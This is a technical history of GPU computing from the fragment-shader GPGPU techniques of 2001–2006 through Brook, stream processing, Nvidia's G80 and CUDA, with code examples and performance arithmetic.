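By 2004, a fragment shader could do long floating-point calculations with loops and conditions, on a card made for games. It could still do much less than a CPU. Shaders had no true integers and could not manipulate individual bits until version 4.0, according to Wikipedia's table. EVGA had told its customers in the DirectX 8 era that programmable graphics hardware was not meant to replace a general-purpose CPU, because a shader's result was always the value of a pixel or a vertex. A fragment shader could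 read from anywhere in a texture, but it could write only to its own pixel, and no other fragment could see the result during the same pass. To blur an image, for example, a game had to draw the scene, save it as a texture, and then draw a full-screen rectangle with a shader that averaged neighboring points of that texture.

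## Scientific calculations written as drawing commands, 2001–2006

A fragment shader outputs up to four numbers, which the card normally stores as the red, green, blue and transparency of one pixel. A programmer can also treat them as temperatures, forces or matrix entries. Around 2001 a few researchers began to do this systematically, and the practice became known as GPGPU, for general-purpose computing on GPUs. They didn't need help from the chip makers, because their programs sent the card ordinary drawing commands.

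Göddeke's TU Dortmund lecture slides, *GPU Computing with CUDA* (2009), describe slow progress in the DirectX 8 period, when most simulations only had to look right. Graphics cards of that generation used fixed-point numbers, which were too imprecise for most science. Göddeke dates the first real wave of general-purpose computing on GPUs (GPGPU) to 2003–2006, after DirectX 9 cards had introduced floating-point arithmetic and a proper way to draw into a texture instead of onto the screen.

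### The gap in speed and price

Graphics processors attracted researchers because they could do arithmetic faster than CPUs. Dally and colleagues give peak rates of 108 billion FLOPS for a GeForce 6 and 8 billion for a CPU of the time, a ratio of more than 13. Researchers who published during the period usually claimed a smaller advantage. In 2004 Ian Buck and Tim Purcell, Stanford doctoral students who did much of the early work, published *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*. They reported over 20 billion multiplications a second for a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra and about 6 billion for a 3 GHz Pentium 4. A year later, in the programming handbook *GPU Gems 2*, Buck reported more than 60 billion operations a second for the newest cards, counting only the fragment units, and 12 billion for the Pentium 4.

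These rates are all theoretical or near-theoretical. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) reports that a benchmark program measured 53 billion floating-point operations per second on a GeForce 6800 Ultra, a card sold for playing games. That is about half the card's peak, but still roughly four to seven times the CPU peak of 8 to 12 billion.

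The gap between GPU and CPU performance was also widening. GPU performance, measured in pixels or vertices per second, grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 a year, while CPU performance grew by a factor of about 1.4. Over four years, this compounds to a factor of between 8 and 28 for GPUs and less than 4 for CPUs. In October 2006, a GeForce 7900 GTX cost $378 and could move 51.2 billion bytes a second to and from its own memory, compared with 8.5 billion for one of Intel's fastest desktop processors.

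### How a drawing becomes a calculation

To use any of this, a programmer had to find a graphics counterpart for every part of an ordinary program. Göddeke's *GPGPU::Basic Math Tutorial* summarizes the translation in three equations: arrays are textures, kernels are shaders, and computing is drawing. A kernel is a function applied independently to many pieces of data, and in a CPU program it would be the body of a loop.

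Harris, an Nvidia engineer who wrote another chapter of *GPU Gems 2*, describes much the same procedure:

1. The program copies the input arrays into textures in the card's memory.
2. It loads a fragment shader that calculates one element of the output array.
3. It selects an empty texture as the destination, in place of the screen.
4. It draws a rectangle with exactly as many pixels as the output array has elements. The hardware generates one fragment per pixel and runs the shader on each.
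5. The finished picture is the output array. The program copies it back to the CPU or uses it as an input texture for the next step.

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices shows the procedure at its smallest:

```
A = 1  2        B = 5  6
    3  4            7  8
```

Each matrix becomes a texture two pixels wide and two pixels high, with one number per pixel. The output also has four entries, and the shader has to compute whichever one belongs to its own pixel:

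```
float main(float2 p : TEXCOORD0,
           uniform samplerRECT A,
           uniform samplerRECT B) : COLOR
{
    return f1texRECT(A, float2(0.5, p.y)) * f1texRECT(B, float2(p.x, 0.5))
         + f1texRECT(A, float2(1.5, p.y)) * f1texRECT(B, float2(p.x, 1.5));
}
```

The function f1texRECT reads one number from a texture at a given position. Positions refer to the centers of pixels, so the first column or row is at 0.5 and the second at 1.5. The variable p is the fragment's position, with p.x for its column and p.y for its row. The shader goes along one row of A and down one column of B, multiplies the entries in pairs and adds the products.

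The program now draws a rectangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). It switches off perspective, so that one unit is one pixel, and gives each corner its own coordinates as a texture position. The fixed circuits that would normally blend colors or texture positions across a triangle blend these coordinates instead, so each fragment receives the right array index without any instruction to compute it. Four fragments result:

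| Position (column, row) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 | 19 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 | 22 |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 | 43 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 | 50 |

Those are the entries of the product. An ordinary frame buffer limits every value to the range from 0 to 1, so it would have stored them as four white pixels. The method therefore needed floating-point textures that never appear on the screen.

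To multiply matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, the program draws a larger rectangle, which starts a million fragments, and each fragment adds up 1,000 products. A GeForce 6 could do this in a loop, but shader version 2.0 had no loops and allowed only 32 texture instructions, so the programmer had to split the work into passes. Each product needs two texture reads, and every pass after the first needs one more to fetch the sum so far. The first pass can therefore handle 16 products and each later pass 15, so the multiplication takes at least 67 passes. Each pass writes a million partial sums to memory for the next to read. Programmers reduced the number of reads by packing four matrix entries into the four color channels of a pixel.

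Simulations also ran as a series of passes. Harris gives the example of simulating clouds on a grid, where each step updates every cell from its old value and those of its neighbors. A shader could not safely read a texture while the card was drawing into it, so the program kept two copies of the grid and swapped their roles after each pass.

Finding a single total or maximum took repeated passes. For a maximum, a shader read each square of four values and wrote the largest to an image half as wide and half as high. The program repeated this step until one value remained. According to Buck and Purcell, a 1024 by 1024 image took ten passes.

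### What made it painful

A fragment shader could write only to its own pixel, a limit newcomers soon ran into. It could read from a computed address (a gather) but could not write to one (a scatter, such as `a[i] = x` with a calculated `i`). Histograms, hash tables and the common sorting method quicksort all depend on scatter.

Programmers could sometimes avoid a scatter by having each result read its own inputs. Buck's example is a set of weights connected by springs. A CPU program goes through the springs and adds each one's force to the weights at its two ends, which is a scatter. On a GPU, a first pass wrote each spring's force to the spring's own pixel. A second pass then ran once per weight and read the forces of the springs attached to that weight. This works as long as the springs attached to each weight are known in advance. It doesn't work for particles that drift from one grid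 cell to another, so programmers usually sorted those particles by destination first.

Sorting was also inefficient. Bitonic merge sort, the method that suited the hardware, needs 210 passes to sort 1,048,576 elements, or about 220 million shader runs, while a good CPU routine needs about 21 million comparisons. Buck and Purcell sorted 4,096 elements in 20 milliseconds and conceded that a CPU would often be faster, unless the data already had to be on the card. Vertex programs offered another way to scatter values, since the position of a vertex determines where its pixel lands. A program could draw one point for each value, but this used the triangle-filling hardware inefficiently.

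The ban on scatter, like the early limits on vertex programs, meant the hardware did not have to check whether shaders affected one another. Games benefited far more from this than they would have from the ability to build hash tables.

The lack of integers caused errors that were hard to find. Shaders had to use floating-point numbers as array indices, and those represent every whole number exactly only up to a limit: 16,777,216 for Nvidia's 32-bit format, 131,072 for ATI's 24-bit format and 2,048 for Nvidia's faster 16-bit format. A program that used a 16-bit index to read element 3,079 would get element 3,078 or 3,080 instead, with no error message. A single 24-bit index could not number all the pixels of a 1,000 by 1,000 texture. GPUs also lacked bit operations, which made them a poor choice for cryptography, and 64-bit floating-point numbers, which many large scientific simulations needed.

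The time spent copying data often decided whether using a graphics card was worthwhile. Cards on the older AGP connection could receive data up to eight times as fast as they sent it back, because games rarely need a picture returned to the CPU. PCI Express cards were faster, at about 3.2 billion bytes a second, but Buck showed that copying could still take longer than doing the calculation on the CPU. His example was adding two lists of a million 4-byte numbers each. Sending both lists to the card takes 2.5 milliseconds, and fetching the result takes another 1.25. A Pentium 4 could add about 700 million pairs a second, so it would finish in 1.4 milliseconds, before the second list had reached the card.

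Every pass also took time to set up, and for a short shader the setup could take longer than the calculation. A large part of the chip was often idle. A GeForce 6800 Ultra had 16 fragment processors and 6 vertex processors, but scientific programs relied mostly on the fragment processors, because there were more of them and their results went almost directly to memory.

With enough passes, the method could handle a very wide range of calculations. Getting a speedup from it was difficult. According to Owens and colleagues, this often took experts in computer graphics working alongside experts in the scientific field.

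### Ray tracing and equation solvers

Ray tracing works in the opposite direction from the graphics pipeline. For each pixel, the program follows a line of sight into the scene to find the first triangle it hits, and can continue from there to find reflections and shadows. In *Ray Tracing on Programmable Graphics Hardware*, Purcell, Buck and colleagues (2002) divided this work into kernels and stored the scene in textures so that a shader could look up any triangle.

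The ray tracer in "Ray Tracing on Programmable Graphics Hardware" (2002) was designed before cards with floating-point fragment shaders were on sale, so it ran on a simulator of next-generation hardware. The paper compared a chip that could not branch, and therefore needed many passes, with one that could. It concluded that ray tracing on graphics hardware "could prove to be faster" than on a CPU. This was weak evidence about performance, since nobody had built the chip. CPU ray tracers were improving too, and well-tuned code on an 800 MHz Pentium III already traced between 200,000 and 1.5 million rays a second. The paper's prediction that the graphics pipeline would probably evolve into a general programmable stream processor is more impressive. By 2003 a ray tracer based on the same design was running on an actual card, as part of a program that also simulated indirect light.

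Solving systems of linear equations mattered to more scientists, because simulations of heat, fluid or stress on a grid often require it, with one unknown for each cell. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells gives a matrix with a million rows, but each row may have only five nonzero entries, because a cell directly affects only its neighbors. In 2003, Krüger and Westermann presented a solver for such systems in *Linear Algebra Operators for GPU Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, and Bolz and colleagues presented another, which ran on a GeForce FX, in *Sparse Matrix Solvers on the GPU*.

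Both used the conjugate gradient method, which starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. Each round consists of steps that fit the drawing method:

- To multiply the matrix by the current list of values, the fragment for each cell reads its few neighbors and adds up the products.
- To compute a dot product, one pass multiplies two lists entry by entry, and a series of shrinking passes adds up the results.
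- To update the guess, one pass adds a multiple of one list to another.

A solver may need hundreds of rounds, but the lists can stay on the card throughout. The CPU needs only an occasional number to decide when to stop, so little data has to be copied between them.

These solvers probably lack the high arithmetic intensity that Harris cites as the reason linear equations are a good example of a GPU task. Each nonzero entry of the matrix is used in a single multiply–add per round, about one operation per number moved, so memory speed limits the solvers. Buck and Purcell put the memory bandwidth of the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra at 25.3 billion bytes a second and that of the Pentium 4 at just under 6 billion. A realistic ceiling on the GPU's speed advantage was therefore about fourfold, well below what the FLOPS figures suggested.

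Matrix multiplication, on which Crow's GPU had performed worse than a CPU, was limited instead by GPUs' small caches. Buck explains that the texture cache only had to hold the few pixels needed to smooth a texture, while a Pentium 4 had megabytes of cache.

### Brook for GPUs

Buck argued in a 2003 talk that GPUs would become a powerful computing resource only if programmers had the right abstraction of the hardware, meaning a description that leaves out the triangles and textures. His group's proposal was a small extension of C, which Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004), in *Brook for GPUs*, presented together with a compiler. A kernel that multiplies one list by a number and adds another list looks like this:

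```
kernel void saxpy(float alpha, float x<>, float y<>,
                  out float result<>)
{
    result = alpha * x + y;
}
```

The angle brackets mark streams, which are collections of data that the kernel processes one element at a time. The programmer calls saxpy like any other function. The compiler turns it into a fragment shader, and Brook's library puts the streams into textures, draws the rectangle and makes extra passes if the card needs them. This removed much of the tedium but left most of the restrictions in place. For example, the kernel still can't write to an address of its choice.

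The group tested five programs: the saxpy operation above, matrix-vector multiplication, a Fourier transform, image segmentation (dividing a picture into regions) and ray tracing. They ran the programs on ATI's Radeon X800 and Nvidia's GeForce 6800 and compared them with tuned code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, including Intel's mathematics library. The Brook versions performed about as well as GPU code written by hand and ran up to seven times faster than the CPU versions.

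The figure of seven was the best result among the five programs. The ATI card computed with 24-bit numbers and the CPU with 32-bit ones, so they were not doing quite the same work. For saxpy, as for Buck's two lists, any gain depends on the data already being on the card.

The paper analyzes when a GPU can outperform a CPU. In a simple version of the calculation, copying data can cancel a sevenfold speedup. If a kernel takes g milliseconds on the GPU and 7g on the CPU, and copying the data to the GPU and back takes t milliseconds, the GPU is faster overall only if t + g is less than 7g, which means g must be more than a sixth of t. If copying takes 6 milliseconds, a kernel that needs 1 millisecond on the GPU only breaks even. To benefit from the GPU, a program therefore had to do enough computation on its data to outweigh the time spent copying.

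Pat Hanrahan, who had helped design RenderMan's shading language, led the Brook work. In *Stream Programming Environments*, he counted 6,300 downloads of Brook in the eight months after its release in December 2003. That is a respectable number for a research compiler, though downloads don't measure use. A similar language, Sh, became the basis of a company called RapidMind. Göddeke also lists Acceleware and PeakStream among the first commercial ventures in the field.

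### Stream processing at Stanford

Brook began as a language for stream processing, not for graphics. Stream processing organizes a computation as kernels that pass data to one another, so that little of the data travels to main memory.

Suppose three kernels process a list in turn, and each does 10 operations per element. If each kernel reads its input from memory and writes its output back, the chip moves six numbers for each element and does 30 operations, or 5 operations per number. If the first two kernels leave their results on the chip for the next one, the chip reads only the original input from memory and writes only the final output. That is two numbers for the same 30 operations, or 15 per number, so the same memory bandwidth can keep three times as many arithmetic units busy.

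William Dally's group at Stanford designed a chip called Imagine around this idea, mainly for processing images and other signals. It had 48 arithmetic units and a large on-chip store that held streams between kernels. The programmer described the streams explicitly, so the chip did not need the elaborate circuits a CPU uses to predict which data will be reused. John Owens, first author of the GPGPU survey, wrote his doctoral thesis about running computer graphics on this kind of machine.

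Merrimac was a plan to build scientific supercomputers from stream processors. Dally, Hanrahan and nine others, including Buck, presented it at a supercomputing conference in November 2003. The design was supposed to scale from a $20,000 workstation to a $20 million machine capable of 2 million billion operations a second. It relied on the same saving in memory bandwidth as the three-kernel example. Arithmetic units are cheap and memory bandwidth is expensive, so a machine that needs less bandwidth per operation can include many more units.

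A graphics card of 2004 was only partly a stream processor in this sense. It ran one kernel on many independent elements, which was enough for Brook's programming model. But it could store a stream between kernels only in its main memory, so three Brook kernels in a row required all six memory transfers unless the programmer merged them into one. Imagine's arrangement was better for scientific work, but millions of people were already buying graphics cards.

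### From Stanford to Nvidia

Dally began advising Nvidia in 2003, and Buck joined the company in 2004, two years before he completed his thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware* (Buck, 2006). Dally had designed stream processors, and Buck knew in detail the problems with using a graphics card as one.

Dally and Hanrahan (2026), in *Communications of the ACM*, go further, arguing that government-funded academic research on parallel computing, stream processing, shading languages and programmable GPUs "directly led to the development of GPU computing". Both were leading figures in that research, so they are assessing the influence of their own work. But the movement of people and the order of events both support their claim, since Stanford had a C-like language for GPUs before Nvidia sold one.

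The word "directly" is harder to accept. Game developers wanted longer shaders, branches and better arithmetic for their own reasons, and Microsoft was already planning integer support for the next version of its graphics interface. Göddeke adds that hardware vendors had begun to see a market. Chip makers would probably have made fragment processors more flexible even if no scientists had asked. Game developers had much less need for a way to program the chip without drawing anything, which was the problem Buck had been working on at Stanford.

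## Unified processors and CUDA, 2006–2007

When Nvidia redesigned its GPUs for a new generation of games, it also gave programmers a way to use them without drawing anything. In November 2006 it released the GeForce 8800, a graphics card whose chip, the G80, replaced separate vertex and fragment units with programmable unified processors, each of which can run any type of shader. Nvidia also announced CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture), a system for programming the chip in an extended version of C. CUDA programs benefited from the unified processors, but Nvidia had good reasons to want them even if the chip were used only for graphics.

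### Why graphics needed one pool of processors

By 2004 vertex shaders and fragment shaders could run much the same programs, yet chip makers still designed a separate processor for each. In *NVIDIA Tesla*, an article by four of the company's engineers, Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008) explain that each new feature made the two processors more alike while adding to the cost of developing both. ("Tesla" was Nvidia's name for the new design.)

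Designers also found it hard to decide how many vertex and fragment units to build. Fragment units usually outnumbered vertex units by about three to one, but no fixed ratio suits every scene. A distant crowd consists of many small triangles, which keep the vertex units busy while fragment units sit idle. The sky behind it may be two large triangles with six vertices and a million fragments, which leave the vertex units with almost nothing to do.

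Suppose a chip has 8 vertex units and 24 fragment units, and each does one piece of work per time step. A scene needs 32 pieces of work, half vertex and half fragment. Both stages run at the same time on different parts of the scene, so the slower one determines how long the scene takes. The vertex units need 16/8 = 2 steps, while the fragment units finish in 16/24 = 2/3 of a step and then sit idle.

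| Vertex work : fragment work | 8 vertex and 24 fragment units | Share of their capacity in use | 32 unified units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 : 24 | 1 step | 100% | 1 step |
| 16 : 16 | 2 steps | 50% | 1 step |
| 2 : 30 | 1.25 steps | 80% | 1 step |

Nvidia's technical brief *GeForce 8800 GPU Architecture Overview* (2006) makes the same point with 12 units. A chip with 4 vertex units and 8 fragment units scores 4 on a scene with heavy vertex work and 8 on one with heavy fragment work. A chip with 12 unified units scores 11 on both, because 11 units do the heavier work and one does the lighter work. These scores are illustrative, not measured. They hold only if a unified unit is as fast and as cheap to make as a specialized one, and if the chip can divide the work perfectly among its units. Lindholm and colleagues call this load balancing one of the more challenging problems in the design.

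DirectX 10, the graphics interface that Microsoft was preparing for Windows Vista, made the ratio even harder to choose, because chip makers now had to guess the right proportions of three kinds of work. It added a third programmable stage, the geometry shader, which takes in a whole triangle and can put out several triangles or none. DirectX 10 also specified one instruction set for all three stages, but it left chip makers free to decide whether one kind of processor would run them all. Nvidia chose unified hardware. Its rival ATI had already designed an early unified GPU for the Xbox 360 game console, which had used it since 2005.

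### The G80 chip

The G80 had 681 million transistors, about twelve times as many as the GeForce 3 of 2001. Its 128 processors were arranged in 16 groups of eight, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The same processors handled vertices, triangles and fragments. The lecture notes *Evolution of Graphics Pipelines* describe the pipeline as a loop that visits these processors three times, with fixed-function circuits doing other tasks in between. Those circuits still filled triangles, filtered textures and compared depths, because they were far more efficient at these tasks than a program.

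Each processor worked on single numbers, while those in earlier GPUs had worked on groups of four. Groups of four suit colors and positions, but adding two single numbers uses only a quarter of a four-number processor. Nvidia's engineers analyzed hundreds of shaders and found that single-number calculations were becoming more common. They estimated that 128 single-number processors could be up to twice as fast as 32 four-number ones. The change also helped scientists, who no longer had to pack matrix entries into color channels to make full use of the hardware.

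Dally and colleagues give the chip a peak of 346 billion floating-point operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 86 billion bytes a second. Both figures follow from the clock rates:

- **Arithmetic:** 128 processors × 2 operations (one multiply–add) × 1.35 billion cycles a second = 346 billion operations a second.
- **Memory:** 48 bytes per transfer × 1.8 billion transfers a second = 86.4 billion bytes a second.

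Other accounts give higher peaks. In its brief, Nvidia claims roughly 520 billion for the same card because it counts an extra multiplication per processor in every cycle. Lindholm and colleagues also count that multiplication and get 576 billion for the GeForce 8800 Ultra, a later card with a faster clock. The extra multiplier only helps programs that have additional multiplications to perform, so 346 billion is the more useful figure.

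At 4 bytes per number, the memory can deliver 86.4/4 = 21.6 billion numbers a second. To reach the peak of 346 billion operations a second, a program must therefore do 346/21.6, or about 16, operations for every number it moves. Few simple programs come close. The saxpy operation from the previous section, which multiplies one list by a constant and adds another list, moves three numbers and does two operations for each element. The memory can handle 7.2 billion elements a second, so saxpy gets at most 14.4 billion operations a second, or 4 percent of the peak.

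Even so, a program limited by memory could run much faster on the G80, which had about ten times the memory bandwidth of a fast desktop processor. In the press release for CUDA, Nvidia (2006) claimed speeds "up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches". Bandwidth cannot account for a factor of 100, so a comparison that shows such a speedup depends heavily on how well the programmer tuned the CPU version.

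### Threads and warps

A thread, in Nvidia's terms, is one run of a program on one piece of data, such as a vertex, a fragment or an element of a list. The G80 groups threads into warps of 32. At each step, a multiprocessor picks one warp and sends the same instruction to all of its threads. Each multiprocessor has only eight processors, so it takes four clock cycles to run the instruction for all 32 threads. In drawing, a warp usually contains eight 2-by-2 squares of fragments.

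Nvidia calls this arrangement SIMT, for single instruction, multiple threads. Its main advantage is that one set of circuits fetches and decodes instructions for 32 threads, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. CPU vector instructions save circuits in a similar way, but they require the programmer or compiler to arrange data in groups of the right width. Under SIMT, the programmer writes an ordinary program for one thread, and the hardware groups threads into warps and tracks which ones are active. Programmers can ignore warps and still get correct results, although their programs may run slowly.

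Warps also let the chip work while it waits for data. A read from the card's main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles. A CPU avoids most such waits with large caches. Each G80 multiprocessor instead holds up to 24 warps, or 768 threads, and can switch from one warp to another without delay because every thread keeps its own registers.

Suppose a read takes 400 cycles. While one warp waits, the other 23 can each issue an instruction, filling 23 × 4 = 92 cycles. If each has five instructions ready, they fill 460 cycles, and the processors stay busy for the whole wait. The technique came from graphics, where shaders constantly wait for textures, and it needs a great many threads. The chip can hold 12,288 at once, so a program that can only be split into a hundred pieces leaves most of the chip idle.

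### What a branch costs

Threads in a warp share each instruction, so when they take different sides of an "if", the multiprocessor runs both paths in turn, as PixelFlow did.

When an "if" sends 16 threads of a warp down a path of 10 instructions and the other 16 down a path of 30, the warp uses 10 + 30 = 40 instruction slots. Each slot has room for 32 threads, so the capacity is 40 × 32 = 1,280 thread-instructions. The threads use 16 × 10 + 16 × 30 = 640 of these, or 50 percent.

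| Threads on the short path | Threads on the long path | Slots | Capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 0 | 32 | 30 | 100% |
| 16 | 16 | 40 | 50% |
| 31 | 1 | 40 | 27% |

If a programmer can sort the data so that all the threads in each warp follow the same branch, half the warps will take 10 slots and half will take 30, for an average of 20. That doubles the speed of this part of the program without changing its arithmetic. Warps don't affect one another, so branching adds time only when threads within the same warp follow different branches.

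Branches waste less work when the group is small. According to Nvidia's brief, the GeForce 7 handled branches in batches of 880 pixels, ATI's X1900 in batches of 48, and the GeForce 8800 in batches of 32 or sometimes 16. If one fragment in a thousand needs the unusual path, and these fragments are scattered at random, a batch of 880 has a 59 percent chance of having to run both paths. For a warp of 32, the chance is about 3 percent. The actual difference is less extreme because neighboring fragments in a real picture tend to take the same path. Still, branches had been nearly useless for many scientific programs on the GeForce 7, and they became practical on the G80.

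### Shared memory and barriers

Fragment shaders could not exchange results during a pass. CUDA let threads cooperate if they belonged to the same block, a group of up to 512 threads that the programmer defined. All the threads of a block ran on one multiprocessor and could read and write its 16 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory, which Nvidia calls shared memory.

Threads in different warps run at different speeds, so a thread may read a number before another thread has written it. The barrier instruction `__syncthreads()` prevents this by making each thread wait until every thread in its block has reached it. Each thread can then read everything the others wrote before the barrier.

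Matrix multiplication shows what this makes possible. A block of 256 threads can calculate a square of 16 by 16 entries in the result, one entry per thread:

1. Each thread copies one number from the first matrix and one from the second into shared memory. Together the threads load two 16 by 16 squares.
2. All threads wait at a barrier, so that nobody reads an empty slot.
3. Each thread does 16 multiply–adds, taking its numbers from shared memory.
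4. All threads wait at a second barrier, so that nobody overwrites a number that another thread still needs. The block then moves on to the next pair of squares.

In each round the block reads 512 numbers from main memory and does 256 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-adds, or 8,192 operations. That is 16 operations per number, just enough for the G80 to reach its peak. The two squares take up only 2 of the 16 kilobytes of shared memory. If the threads did not share, every multiply-add would need two numbers from main memory. The program would then do only one operation per number and reach about 6 percent of the peak, not counting any reads saved by the texture cache. Even the version with shared memory falls short of the peak, because address calculations and barriers also take up instruction slots. But it removes the obstacle that Crow met in 2004, when his GPU lost to a CPU at this task.

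Shared memory helps in a different way when adding up a long list. A fragment program needs ten passes to total a 1,024 by 1,024 image. With shared memory, a block of 256 threads can add 256 numbers while keeping the intermediate sums on the chip. In the first step, 128 threads each add a pair of numbers. In the second, 64 threads do the same, and after eight steps one number remains. Three launches reduce the million values to 4,096 partial sums, then 16, then one. Almost all the memory traffic comes from reading the original list.

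Shared memory speeds up calculations much less when they reuse little data. In *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008) tested it on the multiplication of a sparse matrix by a list of numbers, the main step in the equation solvers of 2003. Keeping part of the list in shared memory made the program about 20 percent faster.

### A short CUDA program

Here is saxpy as a CUDA kernel:

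```
__global__ void saxpy(int n, float a, float *x, float *y)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        y[i] = a * x[i] + y[i];
}
```

The word `__global__` marks a function that the CPU can start on the GPU. Everything else describes the work of a single thread in nearly ordinary C. To start the kernel for lists of n numbers, with a = 2, the CPU program contains this line:

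```
saxpy<<<(n + 255) / 256, 256>>>(n, 2.0f, x, y);
```

The values between the triple brackets are the number of blocks and the number of threads per block. The blocks together form a grid. If n is 1,000, whole-number division gives 1,255/256 = 4 blocks, or 1,024 threads.

Each thread computes i from three built-in variables. `threadIdx` is the thread's position in its block, `blockIdx` is the block's number, and `blockDim` is the number of threads per block. Thread 10 of block 3 computes i = 3 × 256 + 10 = 778, so it updates `y[778]`. The last 24 threads get values of i from 1,000 to 1,023, and the "if" keeps them from writing past the end of the list. They all belong to the same warp, so only one of the 32 warps has threads that take different branches.

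Before the launch, the program reserves memory on the card with `cudaMalloc` and copies the lists there with `cudaMemcpy`. Afterwards it copies the result back. CUDA therefore did not reduce the copying time that had often cancelled the advantage of a GPU.

The same task as a fragment shader looks like this:

```
float main(float2 p : TEXCOORD0,
           uniform float a,
           uniform samplerRECT x,
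           uniform samplerRECT y) : COLOR
{
    return a * f1texRECT(x, p) + f1texRECT(y, p);
}
```

The arithmetic is identical, and most of the difference is in the code around it. The fragment version still needs the drawing method's textures and rectangle, and the programmer has to fold each list into a shape such as 40 by 25 pixels because a texture row can't hold a long list.

CUDA makes saxpy easier to write but hardly any faster, because both versions move three numbers per element. CUDA also lets a program calculate where to write, an operation called scatter that GPGPU programmers had done without. If k is a list of destinations, the programmer can change the last line to `y[k[i]] = a * x[i]`, which a fragment shader cannot express.

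Scatter is slower than orderly writing because the chip can combine a warp's requests into a few large transfers only when its threads use neighboring addresses. If two threads write to the same address, one result is lost. Later chips of the same design added atomic operations, which let many threads safely update one number, such as a count in a histogram.

### The restrictions that remained

Blocks must be independent, because the chip may run them in any order, all at once or one after another. A block cannot wait for a result from another block in the same grid, so a program that needs results from all the blocks has to end the kernel and start a second one.

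This rule allows the same program to run on GPUs of very different sizes. A multiprocessor with room for 768 threads can hold three blocks of 256. A grid of 480 such blocks takes 10 rounds on a G80, which has 16 multiprocessors, and 160 rounds on a small chip with only one. Shaders had scaled in the same way because each fragment was independent. CUDA let threads within a block depend on each other but still required the blocks to be independent.

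Nvidia also kept the arrangement that had let it change its chips without breaking old games. The CUDA compiler translates a kernel into PTX, an intermediate language that stays the same over several generations of chips, and other software then translates PTX into a particular chip's instructions.

The hardware imposed other limits. A kernel could not start another kernel. A function also could not call itself, because tens of thousands of threads would each have needed memory to track unfinished calls. The G80 had no 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it still did not suit many large simulations.

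Within these limits, programmers no longer needed to know graphics. Students in a computer architecture course at the University of Virginia wrote a correct program for k-means clustering, a method for sorting data into groups, after three lectures on CUDA. Nickolls and colleagues, who reported this, had an interest in the result because three of them worked at Nvidia and the fourth taught at Virginia. A correct program is also easier to write than a fast one, which requires attention to warps, shared memory and the order of addresses. Even so, this was a large change from earlier GPU projects, which often needed a graphics expert.

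### What graphics needed anyway

Lindholm and colleagues say that Nvidia developed the graphics features of the chip alongside DirectX 10 and the computing features alongside CUDA. Their article and Nvidia's other documents make it possible to sort most of the new features by purpose:

| Feature of the G80 | Purpose in graphics | Purpose in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Unified processors | balance three kinds of shader | put all the programmable arithmetic to work on one kernel |
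| Integer and bit operations | part of DirectX 10 | exact array positions, cryptography |
| Single-number processors | run long shaders efficiently | run ordinary C efficiently |
| Warps of 32 threads | cheaper branches in shaders | cheaper branches in kernels |
| On-chip shared memory | hold input data for shaders | let threads exchange results |
| Reads and writes at any address | none in DirectX 10 | scatter, ordinary C pointers |
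| Barrier instruction | none in DirectX 10 | let threads cooperate |
| Circuit that hands out blocks | none | start work without drawing |

Shared memory is the only feature whose purpose is in doubt. Nvidia's slides *G8x Hardware Architecture* (2006) list it, together with writes to any address, among the features "designed for general purpose computation". Lindholm and colleagues say that it also holds input data for graphics, so the chip probably needed some memory of this kind for graphics alone, and Nvidia added programmer control of it for computing.

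The more expensive changes therefore had a justification in games. Nvidia added a much shorter list of features that no game of 2006 could use, but without them the chip would have remained hard to use for science. Unified processors with integers would have made fragment programs faster and more accurate, and the programmer would still have had to draw rectangles. (Microsoft later gave games access to similar features through "compute shaders", so some of what Nvidia added for science eventually became useful for graphics too.)

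The project's history suggests that Nvidia made these additions deliberately. Its brief says the design began in the summer of 2002, before Dally began advising the company or Buck joined it, and lists "high-end floating-point computation ability" among the top four goals. Nvidia published that list in 2006, when it had CUDA to sell, so it is weak evidence of what the engineers wanted four years earlier. But Dally and colleagues say that from 2003 Dally worked with Nickolls and Lindholm to bring ideas from stream processing into this chip. Nickolls, who became Nvidia's director of architecture for GPU computing, had earlier co-founded MasPar, a maker of parallel computers, so the G80's designers knew what a parallel computer needed beyond a graphics chip.

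### From announcement to release

Sources date CUDA to either 2006 or 2007 because Nvidia released it in stages. The company announced it on November 8, 2006. TechSpot's *Nvidia CUDA arriving in June* (2007) reports that a first alpha version accompanied the GeForce 8800. On February 16, 2007, Nvidia (2007) announced a public beta of the compiler and development kit, version 0.8. Nvidia's release notes date version 1.0 to June 2007, although StudioDaily's *NVIDIA CUDA* (2007) reported it as newly available in August. Nvidia charged nothing for the compiler.

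Most of the hardware's buyers were not scientists. The Associated Press (2006) reported prices of $599 and $449 for the two GeForce 8800 cards and described the initial market as "hardcore gamers". Nickolls told a conference in 2007 that people bought GPUs for graphics but that "it's just sitting there in your PC most of the time". CUDA 1.0 also ran on cheaper cards such as the GeForce 8500 GT. By the spring of 2008, Nvidia had shipped more than 50 million systems with chips of this design, all of which could run CUDA programs whether or not their owners had any use for them.

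The early versions of CUDA showed that the cards were still display hardware. On a GPU connected to a screen, each kernel launch had to finish within five seconds or it usually failed. Nvidia recommended running CUDA on a second GPU without a screen, so a serious user had to buy two cards.

### ATI Stream

ATI was pursuing the same market under the name "stream computing", and was in some respects earlier. In October 2006, Stanford's Folding@home project, which simulates protein folding on volunteers' computers, released a version for ATI's Radeon X1900 cards. The chip maker AMD bought ATI that same month. In November, AMD introduced Close to Metal, an interface that let programmers use the card's instructions and memory directly, without graphics commands.

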